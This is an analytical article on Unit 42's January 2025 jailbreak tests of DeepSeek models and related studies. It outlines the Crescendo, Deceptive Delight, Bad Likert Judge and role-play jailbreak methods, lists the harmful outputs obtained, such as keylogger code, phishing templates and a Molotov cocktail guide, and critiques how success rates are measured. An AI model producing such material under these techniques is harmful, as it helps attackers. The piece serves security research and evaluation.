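# Unit 42's Jailbreak Tests of DeepSeek Models in January 2025

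## Jailbreaks and the three techniques before January 2025

A jailbreak is input written to make an AI language model produce what its developer trained it to refuse, such as malware code or instructions for a weapon. On 30 January 2025 Unit 42, the threat-research and security-consulting group of the American company Palo Alto Networks, reported that three jailbreak techniques worked on a model from the Chinese AI lab DeepSeek. Interest in DeepSeek had surged at the end of that month, which Computer Weekly said had wiped billions of dollars off the value of companies such as Nvidia.

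Microsoft researchers had published one of the three techniques in April 2024, and Unit 42 had published the other two in October and December of that year. Their inventors had already tested them on models other than DeepSeek's, with high success rates. The DeepSeek result is hard to interpret without knowing those success rates and how researchers measure them.

### Guardrails, filters and open weights

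A model's guardrail is its trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. This tendency is stored in the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and it makes refusal likely but not certain. A content filter is a separate classifier that checks the prompt before the model receives it and the answer before the user does. It can block either one, regardless of how the model would respond. A company that serves a model from its own computers can run both. When researchers switch the filters off in a jailbreak study, they measure only the guardrail.

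DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so anyone can download the trained parameters, run them and alter them. DeepSeek announced its V3 model on 26 December 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion parameters, with 37 billion active for any one token (a word or piece of a word). Its reported scores on a range of standard tests were about as good as those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading American models of the time.

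DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 under a licence that lets anyone use it commercially, and advertised performance on par with OpenAI's o1. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. DeepSeek made it from the base version of V3, mostly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a last training stage that rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness, with harmlessness scored on the chain of thought as well as the final answer. R1 scored 63.7% on a quiz of Chinese factual questions, compared with 68.0% for V3, and DeepSeek attributed the drop mainly to R1 refusing certain questions after its safety training. Training had therefore made R1 refuse some questions, but refusing quiz questions is weak evidence of how it would respond to requests for malware.

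Alongside R1, the company released six distilled models, which are smaller models trained on a larger one's outputs. DeepSeek took existing Qwen and Llama models, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, and trained them on about 800,000 examples that it had curated with R1. It gave them no reinforcement learning, so they skipped the stage that rewarded R1 for harmlessness. IBM's *DeepSeek*, an explainer on the company, warns that they are "fundamentally different from R1" despite the name. A jailbreak result for "DeepSeek" could therefore concern V3, R1 or any of the six distilled models, and these models may have different guardrails.

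### Unit 42's own two techniques

Deceptive Delight, which Unit 42 published in October 2024, is a multi-turn jailbreak, meaning it takes place over several messages. It mixes a harmful topic with harmless ones.

For *Deceptive Delight*, Unit 42 researchers wrote 40 harmful topics in six categories, made five variants of the attack for each topic, and ran every variant five times on each of eight models, for a total of 8,000 cases. An LLM judge (a language model that scores another model's answers) rated each answer from 0 to 5 for harmfulness and again for quality, meaning how relevant and detailed it was. A case counted as a success only if both scores were at least 3. The quality score is useful because without it, one harmful sentence with no real content would count as a successful jailbreak.

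Unit 42 reported the result as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that succeeded. For a baseline, it first sent the harmful topics to the models directly, without a jailbreak, and the ASR was 5.8%. With Deceptive Delight, the average rose to 64.6%. Models that complied more often with direct requests also tended to comply more often under the jailbreak. Unit 42 had switched off all content filters, so these figures measure the models' guardrails and are weak evidence of what a user of a filtered chat service would have encountered.

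The exact figure is uncertain, partly because the same team devised the attack, wrote the topics and instructed the judge. The team warned that its comparison between categories of harm might reflect its choice of topics. For evidence that the judge was reliable, it relied on other people's work, including a benchmark whose LLM judge had agreed with the reference labels 90.7% of the time. But modest judging errors cannot explain a gap between 6% and 65% over thousands of cases.

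PYMNTS's *Unit 42 Warns Developers of Technique That Bypasses LLM Guardrails* dates the release of Bad Likert Judge to 31 December 2024. The technique misuses a model's ability to rate how harmful a text is on a Likert scale, the kind of graded scale used in questionnaires. For *Bad Likert Judge*, Unit 42 ran 1,440 cases on six models, again with an LLM judge, in eight categories, including malware, weapons and leaks of a model's hidden instructions. Average attack success rates across the categories were between 72% and 81% for five of the models and 32% for the other, which Unit 42 called Model 5.

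Unit 42 reported the technique's average effect on ASR inconsistently. Its summary says the technique raised the ASR by "more than 60%" on average, while the body says "over 75 percentage points". These can't both describe the same rise in points, and the larger figure is inconsistent with the results for individual models. Model 6 rose only 28 points, from a baseline of 59.4% to 87.6%. For the six-model average to exceed 75, the other five would have had to rise by more than 84 points on average. Model 1 ended at 77.7%, so it could not have risen that far, and Model 5 rose by much less than 84 points.

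Unit 42's figures for each category suggest that the 75 in the body is the final level, printed as if it were the increase. Excluding leaks of hidden instructions, where the attack failed on every model but one, the six models averaged roughly 75% with the attack and 12% without it, a rise of about 63 points. The summary's "more than 60%" is then right if it means percentage points. SC Media reported a slightly lower average level of about 71.6%, which also rules out a 75-point rise.

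The claim about content filters has a similar flaw. Unit 42 repeated the attack with filters on and reported that they cut the ASR by an average of 89.2 percentage points. That is impossible, because the highest unfiltered rate among the six models was 87.6%. Unit 42 most likely meant a relative cut, with filters stopping 89.2% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. This would lower an average ASR of 75% to about 8%.

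That is still a big effect and probably the most practical finding in the article, but it is close to a best case for the defender. Unit 42 had turned on every filter that its AI services offered, at the strongest setting, for both prompts and answers, and it cautioned that determined attackers could still find ways around them. Filters also offer no protection if nobody installs them, as can happen when people run an open-weight model themselves.

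### Crescendo, and two ways of counting success

Crescendo starts with innocent questions and escalates gradually. Three Microsoft researchers, Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), devised it and tested it on named models in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. They posted the paper on 2 April 2024 and revised it twice, most recently in February 2025. The figures here come from the revised text.

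The researchers first tested the technique by hand, with up to four tries per task, on the public chat services built on GPT-4, Gemini, Claude and Llama 2. It worked for nearly all of the ten forbidden tasks on every service. In two cases, Gemini wrote the forbidden text and a filter then caught it. Most of the other attempts succeeded with the services' ordinary protections in place.

The researchers then automated the attack, using GPT-4 to write the attacker's messages. They drew 50 harmful tasks from AdvBench, a standard collection, and ran each task ten times against GPT-4 and ten times against Gemini Pro. GPT-4 also judged the answers. It sometimes found that an answer had completed the harmful task but did not rate it a success because the answer broke safety rules. The researchers added another round of GPT-4 judging to catch such cases, and read the highest-scoring answers themselves.

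For each model, the researchers reported the average attack success rate (ASR) over all runs, which is the kind of ASR that Unit 42 used, and the share of tasks on which at least one of the ten runs succeeded. The table compares Crescendo with three other techniques that the researchers also ran ten times per task.

| Technique | GPT-4, average of runs | GPT-4, tasks with any success | Gemini Pro, average of runs | Gemini Pro, tasks with any success |
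|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 56.2% | 98% | 82.6% | 100% |
| PAIR | 40.0% | 76% | 33.0% | 80% |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | 37.0% | 86% | 35.4% | 88% |
| Contextual Interaction Attack | 35.6% | 82% | 42.4% | 92% |

In the same experiment, Crescendo succeeded against GPT-4 in a little over half of all runs, and at least once in ten tries on 98% of tasks. The choice of measure can change which technique looks better. On GPT-4, PAIR's average success rate was 3 points higher than many-shot jailbreaking's, but the share of tasks on which it succeeded at least once was 10 points lower.

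If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attack that works 1% of the time. Over 90 attempts, it has about a 60% chance of working at least once, although the attack itself has not improved.

They add that real requests differ in difficulty, and the Crescendo data support this. If all tasks were equally hard, PAIR's 40% average success rate on GPT-4 would imply at least one success in ten runs on more than 99% of tasks, but the actual figure was 76%. PAIR failed in all ten runs on about a quarter of the tasks, so its successes must have been concentrated on the rest, which the average alone would not show.

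So the 64.6% for Deceptive Delight should not be compared with the 98% for Crescendo. Unit 42 ran every topic 25 times on each model (five variants, five repeats). If it had counted topics with any success, its figure would have been at least 64.6% and very likely much higher. The two averages, 64.6% and 56.2%, are also a poor comparison, because the tasks, the judges and what counted as an attempt all differed. One automated Crescendo run could last ten rounds and withdraw and reword a question up to ten times after a refusal. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Microsoft researchers, argues that comparing ASRs is often like judging two medical treatments by comparing two-year survival under one with three-year survival under the other.

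The choice of judge can affect the measured success rate more than any of these factors. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, and 2.7% when an LLM judge assessed whether the answer was specific and convincing. On one of the models, 31 of the 50 final answers only translated the request back into English. Unit 42 and the Microsoft team both used LLM judges that assessed content, which avoids the crudest form of this error, counting every answer without a refusal phrase as a success.

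A model's baseline also depends on how many times each request is sent. When Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 50 harmful requests once each, with no jailbreak, none succeeded by any of their measures. When they sent each request 100 times, the LLM judge rated at least one answer a success for half of the requests, though the answers included some that were incoherent or unrelated. A low baseline from single attempts therefore does not rule out that a guardrail will fail when the same request is repeated.

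### Named and unnamed models

The Crescendo paper is the best evidence that these techniques worked on leading American models before anyone tried them on DeepSeek, because it names its targets: OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini Pro and Gemini Ultra, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Claude 3, and Meta's Llama 2. These were the strong models of early 2024, somewhat older than the GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet against which DeepSeek measured V3. The researchers reported the attack to the affected companies before submitting the paper and gave them three months to work on mitigations. Newer models still seem to have the weakness. In July 2025, *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, by Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, described state-of-the-art models as susceptible to multi-turn attacks.

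Unit 42's own studies are harder to use for this purpose because they do not name the models tested. One article labels them Model 1 to Model 8 and the other Model 1 to Model 6, which Unit 42 said was to avoid creating false impressions about any provider. For Bad Likert Judge, The Hacker News (2025) attributed the six models to Amazon Web Services, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, all American companies. Even if that list is right, readers cannot tell from it whose model was jailbroken 87.6% of the time and whose averaged 32%.

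In both articles, Unit 42 also wrote that it believed most AI models are safe when operated responsibly, and that the jailbreaks targeted edge cases. A month after the Bad Likert Judge article, it published its DeepSeek results, this time naming the developer.

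## What Unit 42 tested on DeepSeek and what it found

Unit 42 published its DeepSeek results in *Recent Jailbreaks Demonstrate Emerging Threat to DeepSeek* on 30 January 2025, ten days after DeepSeek released R1. It added unspecified "clarifications" the next day. CTech's *Palo Alto uncovers DeepSeek AI's dark side* named the author as Kyle Wilhoit, Unit 42's director of threat research. Unit 42's article consists of worked examples with partly redacted screenshots. It gives no success rates, though Unit 42's two earlier studies did.

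### The seven scenarios

Each scenario paired one jailbreak technique with one kind of harmful request.

| Technique | What Unit 42 asked for | What Unit 42 reported getting |
|---|---|---|
| Bad Likert Judge | Code for a keylogger, malware that records keystrokes | Code, plus advice on setting up the software needed to develop it |
| Bad Likert Judge | Ways to steal data from a computer system | Script code and an outline of methods, including how to avoid detection |
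| Bad Likert Judge | Phishing emails | "Highly convincing" templates, plus advice on manipulating the target |
| Crescendo | Instructions for a Molotov cocktail | A step-by-step guide that it called "readily actionable" |
| Crescendo | Instructions for making methamphetamine | Restricted information on drug production, with no output shown |
| Deceptive Delight | Commands for SQL injection, an attack on the database behind a website | Code, with no output shown |
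| Deceptive Delight | A script for running commands remotely on Windows machines | A "semi-rudimentary" script |

Unit 42 described DeepSeek's first answer about malware as a general overview without the detail needed to make working malware. The testers kept asking, and the model then wrote code. Unit 42 did not say how many more prompts this took, but in its earlier Bad Likert Judge study, one or two follow-ups had often been enough to get more harmful detail. In that study, Unit 42 scored answers on a three-point scale, with 2 for an answer on the harmful topic that was too vague to be harmful and 3 for very specific information or detailed steps. DeepSeek's first answer sounds like a 2 and its later ones like a 3.

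Some of the answers included a note that they were for illustration only and should not be used maliciously. The note makes little difference, since the user still got the material.

Unit 42 was most impressed by DeepSeek's phishing emails and its Molotov cocktail guide, which it said required no specialised knowledge or equipment. It was least impressed by the remote-command script, which it called "semi-rudimentary" in the text and "rudimentary" in a caption. These are specialists' judgements from reading the answers. Unit 42 did not report running the code or sending the emails, so "readily actionable" means that the instructions looked usable to an expert.

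The evidence for the methamphetamine and SQL injection scenarios is even weaker, because it consists only of Unit 42's statement that they worked. The same is true of further Crescendo tests on misinformation, hate speech and violence, which Unit 42 reported in one sentence as successful on every topic. Some press accounts claimed more than Unit 42 had. Computer Weekly described the Molotov cocktail as "improvised explosive devices", and CTech wrote of detailed guidance for making explosives and drugs.

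### Which model Unit 42 tested

Unit 42 wrote that its examples came from "one of the most popular and largest open-source distilled models" but did not name the model. Reporters mostly described something other than a distilled model. Axios, in *DeepSeek's models are easier to manipulate than U.S. counterparts, research finds* (2025), and the technology news site Tech Monitor both said that Unit 42 had jailbroken R1. CTech wrote about DeepSeek's chatbot.

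Unit 42's clarifications of 31 January may explain some of this confusion. Unit 42 has not said what it changed, but Computer Weekly quoted a sentence about Molotov cocktails and keyloggers that now also mentions data-theft tools, so Unit 42 seems to have edited at least that sentence after publication. If it added the remark about the distilled model at the same time, the first reporters could not have seen it.

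DeepSeek built the largest of its six distilled models, with 70 billion parameters, from Meta's Llama. It built the next largest, with 32 billion, from Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Either could fit Unit 42's description. DeepSeek's model card for one of the smaller Llama versions describes distillation as a way to give small models the reasoning patterns of a large one.

DeepSeek did not use reinforcement learning on the distilled models, so the tested model's guardrail came from some mixture of the original Llama or Qwen model and the examples curated with R1. R1's harmlessness training could have affected it only indirectly, through those examples. The successful jailbreak of this model is therefore weak evidence about R1, as a failed one would have been.

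There were fairly obvious reasons why the web-hosted versions might respond differently, though Unit 42 wrote that it had "no reason to believe" they would. DeepSeek's own chat service ran V3 and R1, which are about ten times the size of the largest distilled model and were trained differently. The service may also have had a content filter, and Unit 42's own Bad Likert Judge study had found such filters effective.

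Still, Unit 42's guess may have been right. Sam Schechner of the Wall Street Journal reported that the newspaper's own tests had drawn dangerous material from DeepSeek's app. The Indian newspaper Mint reprinted his article as *DeepSeek offers bioweapon, self-harm information* (2025). But the Journal's tests were separate from Unit 42's and used different requests, and Unit 42 published no test of the web versions itself.

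### "Significant bypass rates"

In its summary, Unit 42 claimed "significant bypass rates" and later "high bypass/jailbreak rates", but it gave no figures for either. It also did not report the number of attempts or failures, or how it decided that an answer was a success, and it did not test another model on the same requests for comparison. The testers might have succeeded on the first try in all seven scenarios or needed dozens of tries for each.

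Unit 42 had tested jailbreaks more rigorously in two earlier studies, which ran 8,000 and 1,440 cases, both with a measured baseline. For Bad Likert Judge, Unit 42 also checked its LLM judge against answers that people had scored by hand, and found an accuracy of 0.85. In the Deceptive Delight article, it warned that attack success rates are "inherently subjective" and can often mislead if researchers don't define their methods and thresholds clearly. Haste is the most likely reason the DeepSeek tests were less rigorous, since interest in DeepSeek was at its peak that week.

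Unit 42 showed the model refusing a direct request for a phishing email in the name of a large bank, but showed no direct requests for the other six scenarios. Without this baseline, it is hard to tell whether the jailbreaks were needed. This hardly matters for the Molotov cocktail, since most models would probably refuse a direct request. But system administrators routinely run commands remotely on Windows machines, and security courses teach SQL injection, so a model might well help with both if someone simply asked. If so, the jailbreak achieved nothing in those two scenarios, and their results show which requests DeepSeek's model treats as harmful rather than how easily someone can talk it out of refusing.

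Even if all seven successes were real, they would not show that the model was unusually weak. In the Bad Likert Judge study, the attack succeeded about 75% of the time across the six models, leaving out leaks of hidden instructions. If DeepSeek's model were as weak as that average, testers who tried each of the three Bad Likert Judge scenarios once would succeed in all three about 42% of the time (0.75³). With three tries at each scenario, counting any success, that would rise to about 95%. These figures are rough because they assume that attempts are independent and requests are equally hard, but they suggest that an average model of the time could easily have produced the same results. On malware, Unit 42 had already reached 88% on one of its unnamed models and 90% on another.

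The Crescendo scenarios have the same weakness. The Molotov cocktail and methamphetamine tasks were among the ten that Microsoft's researchers used to test Crescendo by hand in 2024. GPT-4, Gemini, Claude and Llama 2 had mostly failed those tasks before DeepSeek's model did.

Unit 42 also claimed that the jailbreaks needed "little to no specialized knowledge or expertise". This is plausible because all three techniques were public and Unit 42 reported that its existing Deceptive Delight prompts needed only minimal changes. However, the testers belonged to the group that had invented two of the techniques, and Unit 42 repeatedly described their follow-up prompts as "carefully crafted". To test the claim, Unit 42 would have needed testers without that background.

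The examples do support the narrower claim that a model can be jailbroken at all, because one success is enough to show this and the screenshots show several.

### Sam Rubin's comparison with other models

In early February 2025 Sam Rubin, a senior vice president at Unit 42, made a stronger claim to the Wall Street Journal. Ukrainska Pravda, in *DeepSeek R1 is more vulnerable to manipulation than other AI models* (2025), reported that he called DeepSeek "more vulnerable to jailbreaking" than other models. In a longer quotation in Tech Monitor, Rubin said that Unit 42 had achieved jailbreaks "at a much faster rate" and had noted an "absence of minimum guardrails".

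A faster rate could mean fewer messages, less time or a larger share of successful attempts. Unit 42 had published no figures for any of these for DeepSeek. Rubin may have been drawing on unpublished work that nobody outside the company could check. His group had tested other companies' models for its earlier studies, and it wrote only that its "specific examples" came from the distilled model.

The remark about absent guardrails seems to conflict with Unit 42's own article, which opens with DeepSeek's model refusing to write a phishing email. The Journal's reporters also met refusals. According to Tech Monitor, the model rejected a direct request to describe the Holocaust as a hoax and directed users who asked about suicide to emergency hotlines. The reporters got past these protections with simple jailbreaks, so it would be more accurate to call the guardrails weak than absent.

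Other tests supported Rubin's comparison better. Schechner reported that R1 was easier to jailbreak than ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in tests by AI safety experts and the Journal, and Tech Monitor added that ChatGPT had refused similar prompts. The trade publication SecurityWeek reported that the Israeli security firm Kela had broken DeepSeek's guardrails with jailbreaks that no longer worked on ChatGPT. Dyos (2025) reported in *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts* that researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had got R1 to fail on all 50 of their prompts. These results make Rubin's conclusion plausible for R1, but they are not evidence about the distilled model in Unit 42's examples.

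### Whether the answers would help an attacker

Unit 42 conceded that information on Molotov cocktails, keyloggers and data-theft tools is "readily available online". It argued that an unskilled attacker would still have to find that information, put it together and adapt it to a particular purpose, whereas a model with weak guardrails can do all of this on request. Such a model could therefore "lower the barrier to entry" for people who lack the skill and save time for those who have it.

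The keylogger scenario is probably the best illustration. The model wrote code, answered follow-up questions about it and explained which software to install first, which is more like having a tutor than reading a web page. The phishing emails also fit the argument well, because an attacker can judge an email by reading it and can use a good one without changes.

Other scenarios fit less well. Unit 42 says a Molotov cocktail takes no specialised knowledge or equipment to make, so the model had little barrier to lower. A semi-rudimentary script might save an expert some typing, but a novice might not be able to tell whether it works or fix it if it doesn't.

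The main objection is that Unit 42 never measured whether the answers helped anyone. To do that, researchers would have to give one group of people the model and another an ordinary search engine, set both the same task, and compare how many finish and how fast. Unit 42's testers were specialists who already knew what a useful answer would look like and could steer the model towards one. Their results show that the model will supply the material, which is a necessary step in the argument, but they don't show how much difference the material makes. Unit 42's claim that it "could greatly accelerate their operations" is therefore a guess.

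There is some evidence that criminals found DeepSeek worth using. In *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cited the security company Check Point as confirming that criminal networks were using DeepSeek to generate malware that steals login details and payment data. This doesn't show how well those criminals would have managed with another model or with none.

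### Advice to companies, and the products behind it

Unit 42 advised companies to monitor when and how their employees use language models, especially models that the company has not approved. It then recommended Palo Alto Networks' own security products and an assessment by Unit 42. On the same day Anand Oswal (2025), in *DeepSeek's Rise Shows AI Security Remains a Moving Target*, gave fuller advice on the company's blog. Oswal, a senior vice president at Palo Alto Networks, recommended four steps:

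- keep a central inventory of the AI models in use across the organisation
- set a clear policy on which models staff may use
- decide in advance which protections to put on the inputs and outputs of models in production
- limit the ways in which sensitive data could leak through a model

Oswal tied three of the four steps to AI Runtime Security, a Palo Alto Networks product, and twice invited readers to sign up for a free demonstration. The company thus had a commercial reason to present DeepSeek as dangerous and to publish quickly, so phrases like "significant bypass rates" deserve little weight when no numbers come with them. This motive doesn't suggest that the screenshots are false, particularly as other groups jailbroke DeepSeek's models in the same weeks.

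The advice also does little to stop the attackers Unit 42 described, who use a jailbroken model to write malware or phishing emails. They can download an open-weight model and run it on a private computer, where a company's monitoring of its own staff has no effect. Monitoring is a reasonable way to address employees pasting confidential data into an unapproved chatbot, but none of the seven scenarios tested that.

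The jailbreak results matter more directly to a company that builds DeepSeek's model into its own product, such as a customer-service assistant that strangers will try to manipulate. Philippa Cogswell, who runs Unit 42 in Asia, said that companies cannot always trust such models to work as intended and should take this into account before building open-source ones into their business, as IT Voice reported in *Deepseek on behalf of Philippa Cogswell*. For these companies, the best-supported advice is to filter inputs and outputs, because Unit 42 had measured the effect of such filters in its Bad Likert Judge study.

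## Other tests of DeepSeek in early 2025

Unit 42 was one of at least eight groups that published jailbreak tests of DeepSeek's models between 27 January and 10 February 2025. Several of the others reported information that Unit 42's article lacked, such as a success rate, a baseline or the results of the same requests on another company's model.

### Cisco's 50 requests

Cisco, the networking company, reported the highest failure rate on 31 January. Researchers from Robust Intelligence, a start-up that Cisco had bought the year before, worked with the University of Pennsylvania on the test. They drew 50 harmful requests at random from HarmBench, a public benchmark of 400 requests in seven categories, including cybercrime, misinformation and copyright violation. An automated program then tried to jailbreak R1 and five other models into fulfilling them. The assessment cost less than $50.

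The 50 HarmBench prompts were harmful requests, not "common" jailbreaks as Dyos described them in Fortune. Cisco's program searched for a way to jailbreak R1 with each request. Cisco counted a request as a success if the program found any jailbreak for it, but did not say how many tries the program had. The 100% success rate against R1 therefore means that the program eventually found a jailbreak for every request, though R1 may have refused many times first.

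The researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers, to 0. The same prompt then gets more or less the same answer each time, so the program could not succeed just by repeating a prompt. This is a strength of the design, because repeating a request can eventually get past a guardrail, as Nguyen and colleagues found with Llama 2.

It is less clear how harmful R1's answers were. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) describes HarmBench's own scoring method, in which a Llama 2 model trained as a classifier judges most answers and a separate program looks for copied text in the copyright cases. Cisco mentioned only "automatic methods for refusal detection" and human checks. It wrote that every prompt had obtained an "affirmative answer", but such an answer can still be vague or wrong.

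SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* gave 26% for OpenAI's o1-preview and 36% to 96% for the other four comparison models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest figure of those four, and Gizmodo reported that Llama 3.1 had the highest. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell between them. The 86% figure for GPT-4o is less certain because it comes from a reader's comment under Cisco's post.

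| Model | Requests jailbroken, out of 50 | Attack success rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 50 | 100% | 93–100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 48 | 96% | 86–99.5% |
| GPT-4o | 43 | 86% | 73–94% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 | 36% | 23–51% |
| o1-preview | 13 | 26% | 15–40% |

Each interval gives the plausible range for the rate Cisco would have found with a much larger set of similar requests. R1 and Llama differ by two requests. If the two models were equally weak and two failed attacks fell on them at random, both failures would fall on the same model about half the time, so this result is no evidence that R1 was weaker than Llama. R1 and o1-preview differ by 37 requests, which chance cannot explain. If the reader's figure for GPT-4o is right, R1 was probably weaker than GPT-4o too, since chance would produce a gap of seven requests less than 2% of the time.

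These intervals account for chance in which requests Cisco drew, but not for its choice of attack, which can matter more. Days later, the same six researchers published a paper on an attack they had designed, *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025). It also used 50 HarmBench requests and reported a 100% rate for DeepSeek, but its rate for o1-preview was 56%, more than double Cisco's 26% and well outside Cisco's interval. R1 still did much worse than o1-preview, but the gap was 44 points instead of 74. Because R1 failed on every request in both tests, neither could show how much effort it took to break, which might have separated it from Llama.

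### Did cheap training weaken R1?

Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cost-efficient training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". It named three: reinforcement learning, chain-of-thought self-evaluation and distillation.

The test can't support this suggestion, because it compared finished models from different companies, which differed in data, size, safety work and much else. The results don't fit the suggestion very well either. OpenAI's o1-preview also reasons through a chain of thought, yet it resisted best. Llama 3.1 405B is not a reasoning model, and it did about as badly as R1. DeepSeek used distillation only to make the smaller models, so it could hardly have weakened R1.

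A better test would have been to try the same attack on V3 and R1, which DeepSeek built from the same base model. If V3 had resisted much better, something in R1's later training would probably be the cause. Researchers would need versions of R1 that each skipped one training stage to find out which part was responsible.

A simpler explanation is that DeepSeek gave safety a low priority, as one reader suggested in a comment on Cisco's post. The testers in The Japan News' *DeepSeek AI model generates information usable in crime* (2025) also thought DeepSeek had probably put getting to market ahead of security. This is also a guess, but it would explain the results without blaming any training method.

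### KELA, Enkrypt AI and Qualys

The Israeli security firm KELA published its findings on 27 January, three days before Unit 42. KELA's *DeepSeek R1 Exposed* (2025) reports that jailbreaks from early 2023, which tell a model to play a character without ethics, still worked on R1 and produced malware code, among other things. At least some of the examples came from DeepSeek's own chat service, so they are evidence about the hosted version, which Unit 42 had not tested. Like Unit 42, KELA gave examples but no success rate.

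KELA noted that OpenAI had already patched one of these jailbreaks in GPT-4 and GPT-4o, at least for the prompt "in its original form", which suggests that a reworded version might still work. OpenAI had spent two years with the chance to train its models against well-known prompts, while R1 was a week old. The comparison may therefore reflect patching more than how well the guardrails would handle a new attack. It still matters in practice, because old jailbreaks are the easiest for an unskilled attacker to find.

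Another of KELA's examples is weaker. DeepSeek produced a table of private details about OpenAI employees, a request GPT-4o had refused, but KELA concluded that the details appeared to be false.

Enkrypt AI, an American company that sells AI security software, reported in its *Red Teaming Report* (2025) that R1 produced harmful content in 45% of the tests designed to elicit it, insecure code in 78% and biased output in 83%. The report does not give the number of tests. The testers hid harmful goals inside stories or used a prompt that changed in response to the model's replies.

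For harmful output, insecure code and bias, Enkrypt AI (2025) chose comparisons that made R1 look bad. Its press release led with the claim that R1 was 11 times more likely than o1 to generate harmful output, but its full report also puts R1 at 2.5 times GPT-4o's rate. Dividing R1's rate of 45% by these ratios gives about 4% for o1 and 18% for GPT-4o. For insecure code, the report puts R1 at 4.5 times o1's rate but only 1.25 times GPT-4o's, so GPT-4o must have failed about 62% of the time. On bias, R1 was similar to both OpenAI models, and the headline figure of "3x" compares it with Claude 3 Opus.

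Some of the requests were also not obviously harmful. The report's sample request for insecure code is for an old and ordinary programming technique, and its sample for chemical and biological weapons is a biochemistry question about how a known agent affects DNA. The press release nevertheless referred to "functional hacking tools", though the report does not mention running any of the code. Chouldechova and colleagues found the same problem with the requests in a larger jailbreak study, judging that only one of its ten "harmful" requests about political activities clearly broke OpenAI's rules.

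The security company Qualys tested a much smaller model, the 8-billion-parameter distilled version that DeepSeek built from Llama. *DeepSeek Failed Over Half of the Jailbreak Tests by Qualys TotalAI* (Bachwani, 2025) reports that the model failed 61% of 891 assessments, in which Qualys asked it questions in 16 categories and an LLM judge scored the answers. The model also failed 58% of 885 jailbreak tests, which used 18 types of jailbreak.

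The model failed slightly less often with jailbreaks (58%) than without them (61%), probably because the test without jailbreaks had little to do with refusing harmful requests. Its categories include factual errors, profanity, legal information and encouraging users to rely too much on AI. The 58% can be compared with the results of other jailbreak tests, but Qualys tested no other model. Testing an original Llama model of the same size would have shown whether DeepSeek's distillation weakened the guardrail.

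### Tests by academics, a nonprofit and a newspaper

Three groups that don't sell security products also tested DeepSeek. In *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025) sent 1,260 unsafe prompts to the 70-billion-parameter distilled model and to a test version of OpenAI's o3-mini. The prompts combined 14 kinds of harm with different writing styles and persuasion techniques. GPT-3.5 judged the answers, and the researchers then checked every answer it had not rated safe. DeepSeek's model gave 151 unsafe answers (12.0%) and o3-mini gave 15 (1.2%).

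The tenfold gap overstates the difference between the two models' guardrails, as the researchers more or less acknowledged. OpenAI's service rejected 565 of the prompts as policy violations, apparently before they reached o3-mini, whereas the researchers ran DeepSeek's model on their own server with no filter. Leaving out the rejected prompts raises o3-mini's rate only to 2.2%, but those prompts were probably the most blatant, and nobody knows how o3-mini would have handled them. The result is better evidence of how OpenAI's filtered service compares with an unfiltered copy of DeepSeek's model.

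FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, tried about a dozen jailbreaks on the full R1, the same 70-billion-parameter distilled model and three American models. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025) concluded that R1 seemed "somewhat less robust" than the others, and that the differences varied a lot between jailbreaks. The gap was largest for non-violent crimes such as fraud and cybercrime. The paper warned that some jailbreaks weaken the request so much that the answer is nearly harmless, and that the LLM judge used in the tests could still give such an answer a high score.

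Murphy and colleagues also tested models without a jailbreak. The distilled model refused almost every harmful request, as did GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Because the distilled model is one of the two that fit Unit 42's description of what it had tested, Unit 42's jailbreaks probably made a difference, at least for the plainly harmful requests.

The Wall Street Journal's reporters used jailbreaks to make DeepSeek's app produce a plan for a bioweapon attack, a pro-Hitler manifesto and a social media campaign promoting self-harm among teenagers. ChatGPT refused the same requests, according to Ukrainska Pravda. The comparison is fair but limited to a handful of cases. It would also favour ChatGPT if the reporters kept rewording each request until DeepSeek's app complied and only then tried it on ChatGPT. Tech Monitor reported that CalypsoAI, another security company, got advice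 from R1 on evading the police.

### Why the percentages don't form a ranking

Another vendor, AppSOC, reported a 91% failure rate for R1 under jailbreaks, according to HotHardware's *DeepSeek Test Exposes A Nightmare Of Security And Harmful Content Flaws*. Press reports in those weeks thus gave at least five failure rates for "DeepSeek".

| Test | Model | What the percentage counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
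| Cisco | R1 | Harmful requests for which any jailbreak worked | 100% |
| AppSOC, via HotHardware | R1 | Failed jailbreak tests | 91% |
| Qualys, via Bachwani | Distilled, 8 billion parameters | Single jailbreak attempts that worked | 58% |
| Enkrypt AI | R1 | Harmful-content tests that worked, number not given | 45% |
| Arrieta and colleagues | Distilled, 70 billion parameters | Unsafe answers to 1,260 prompts | 12% |

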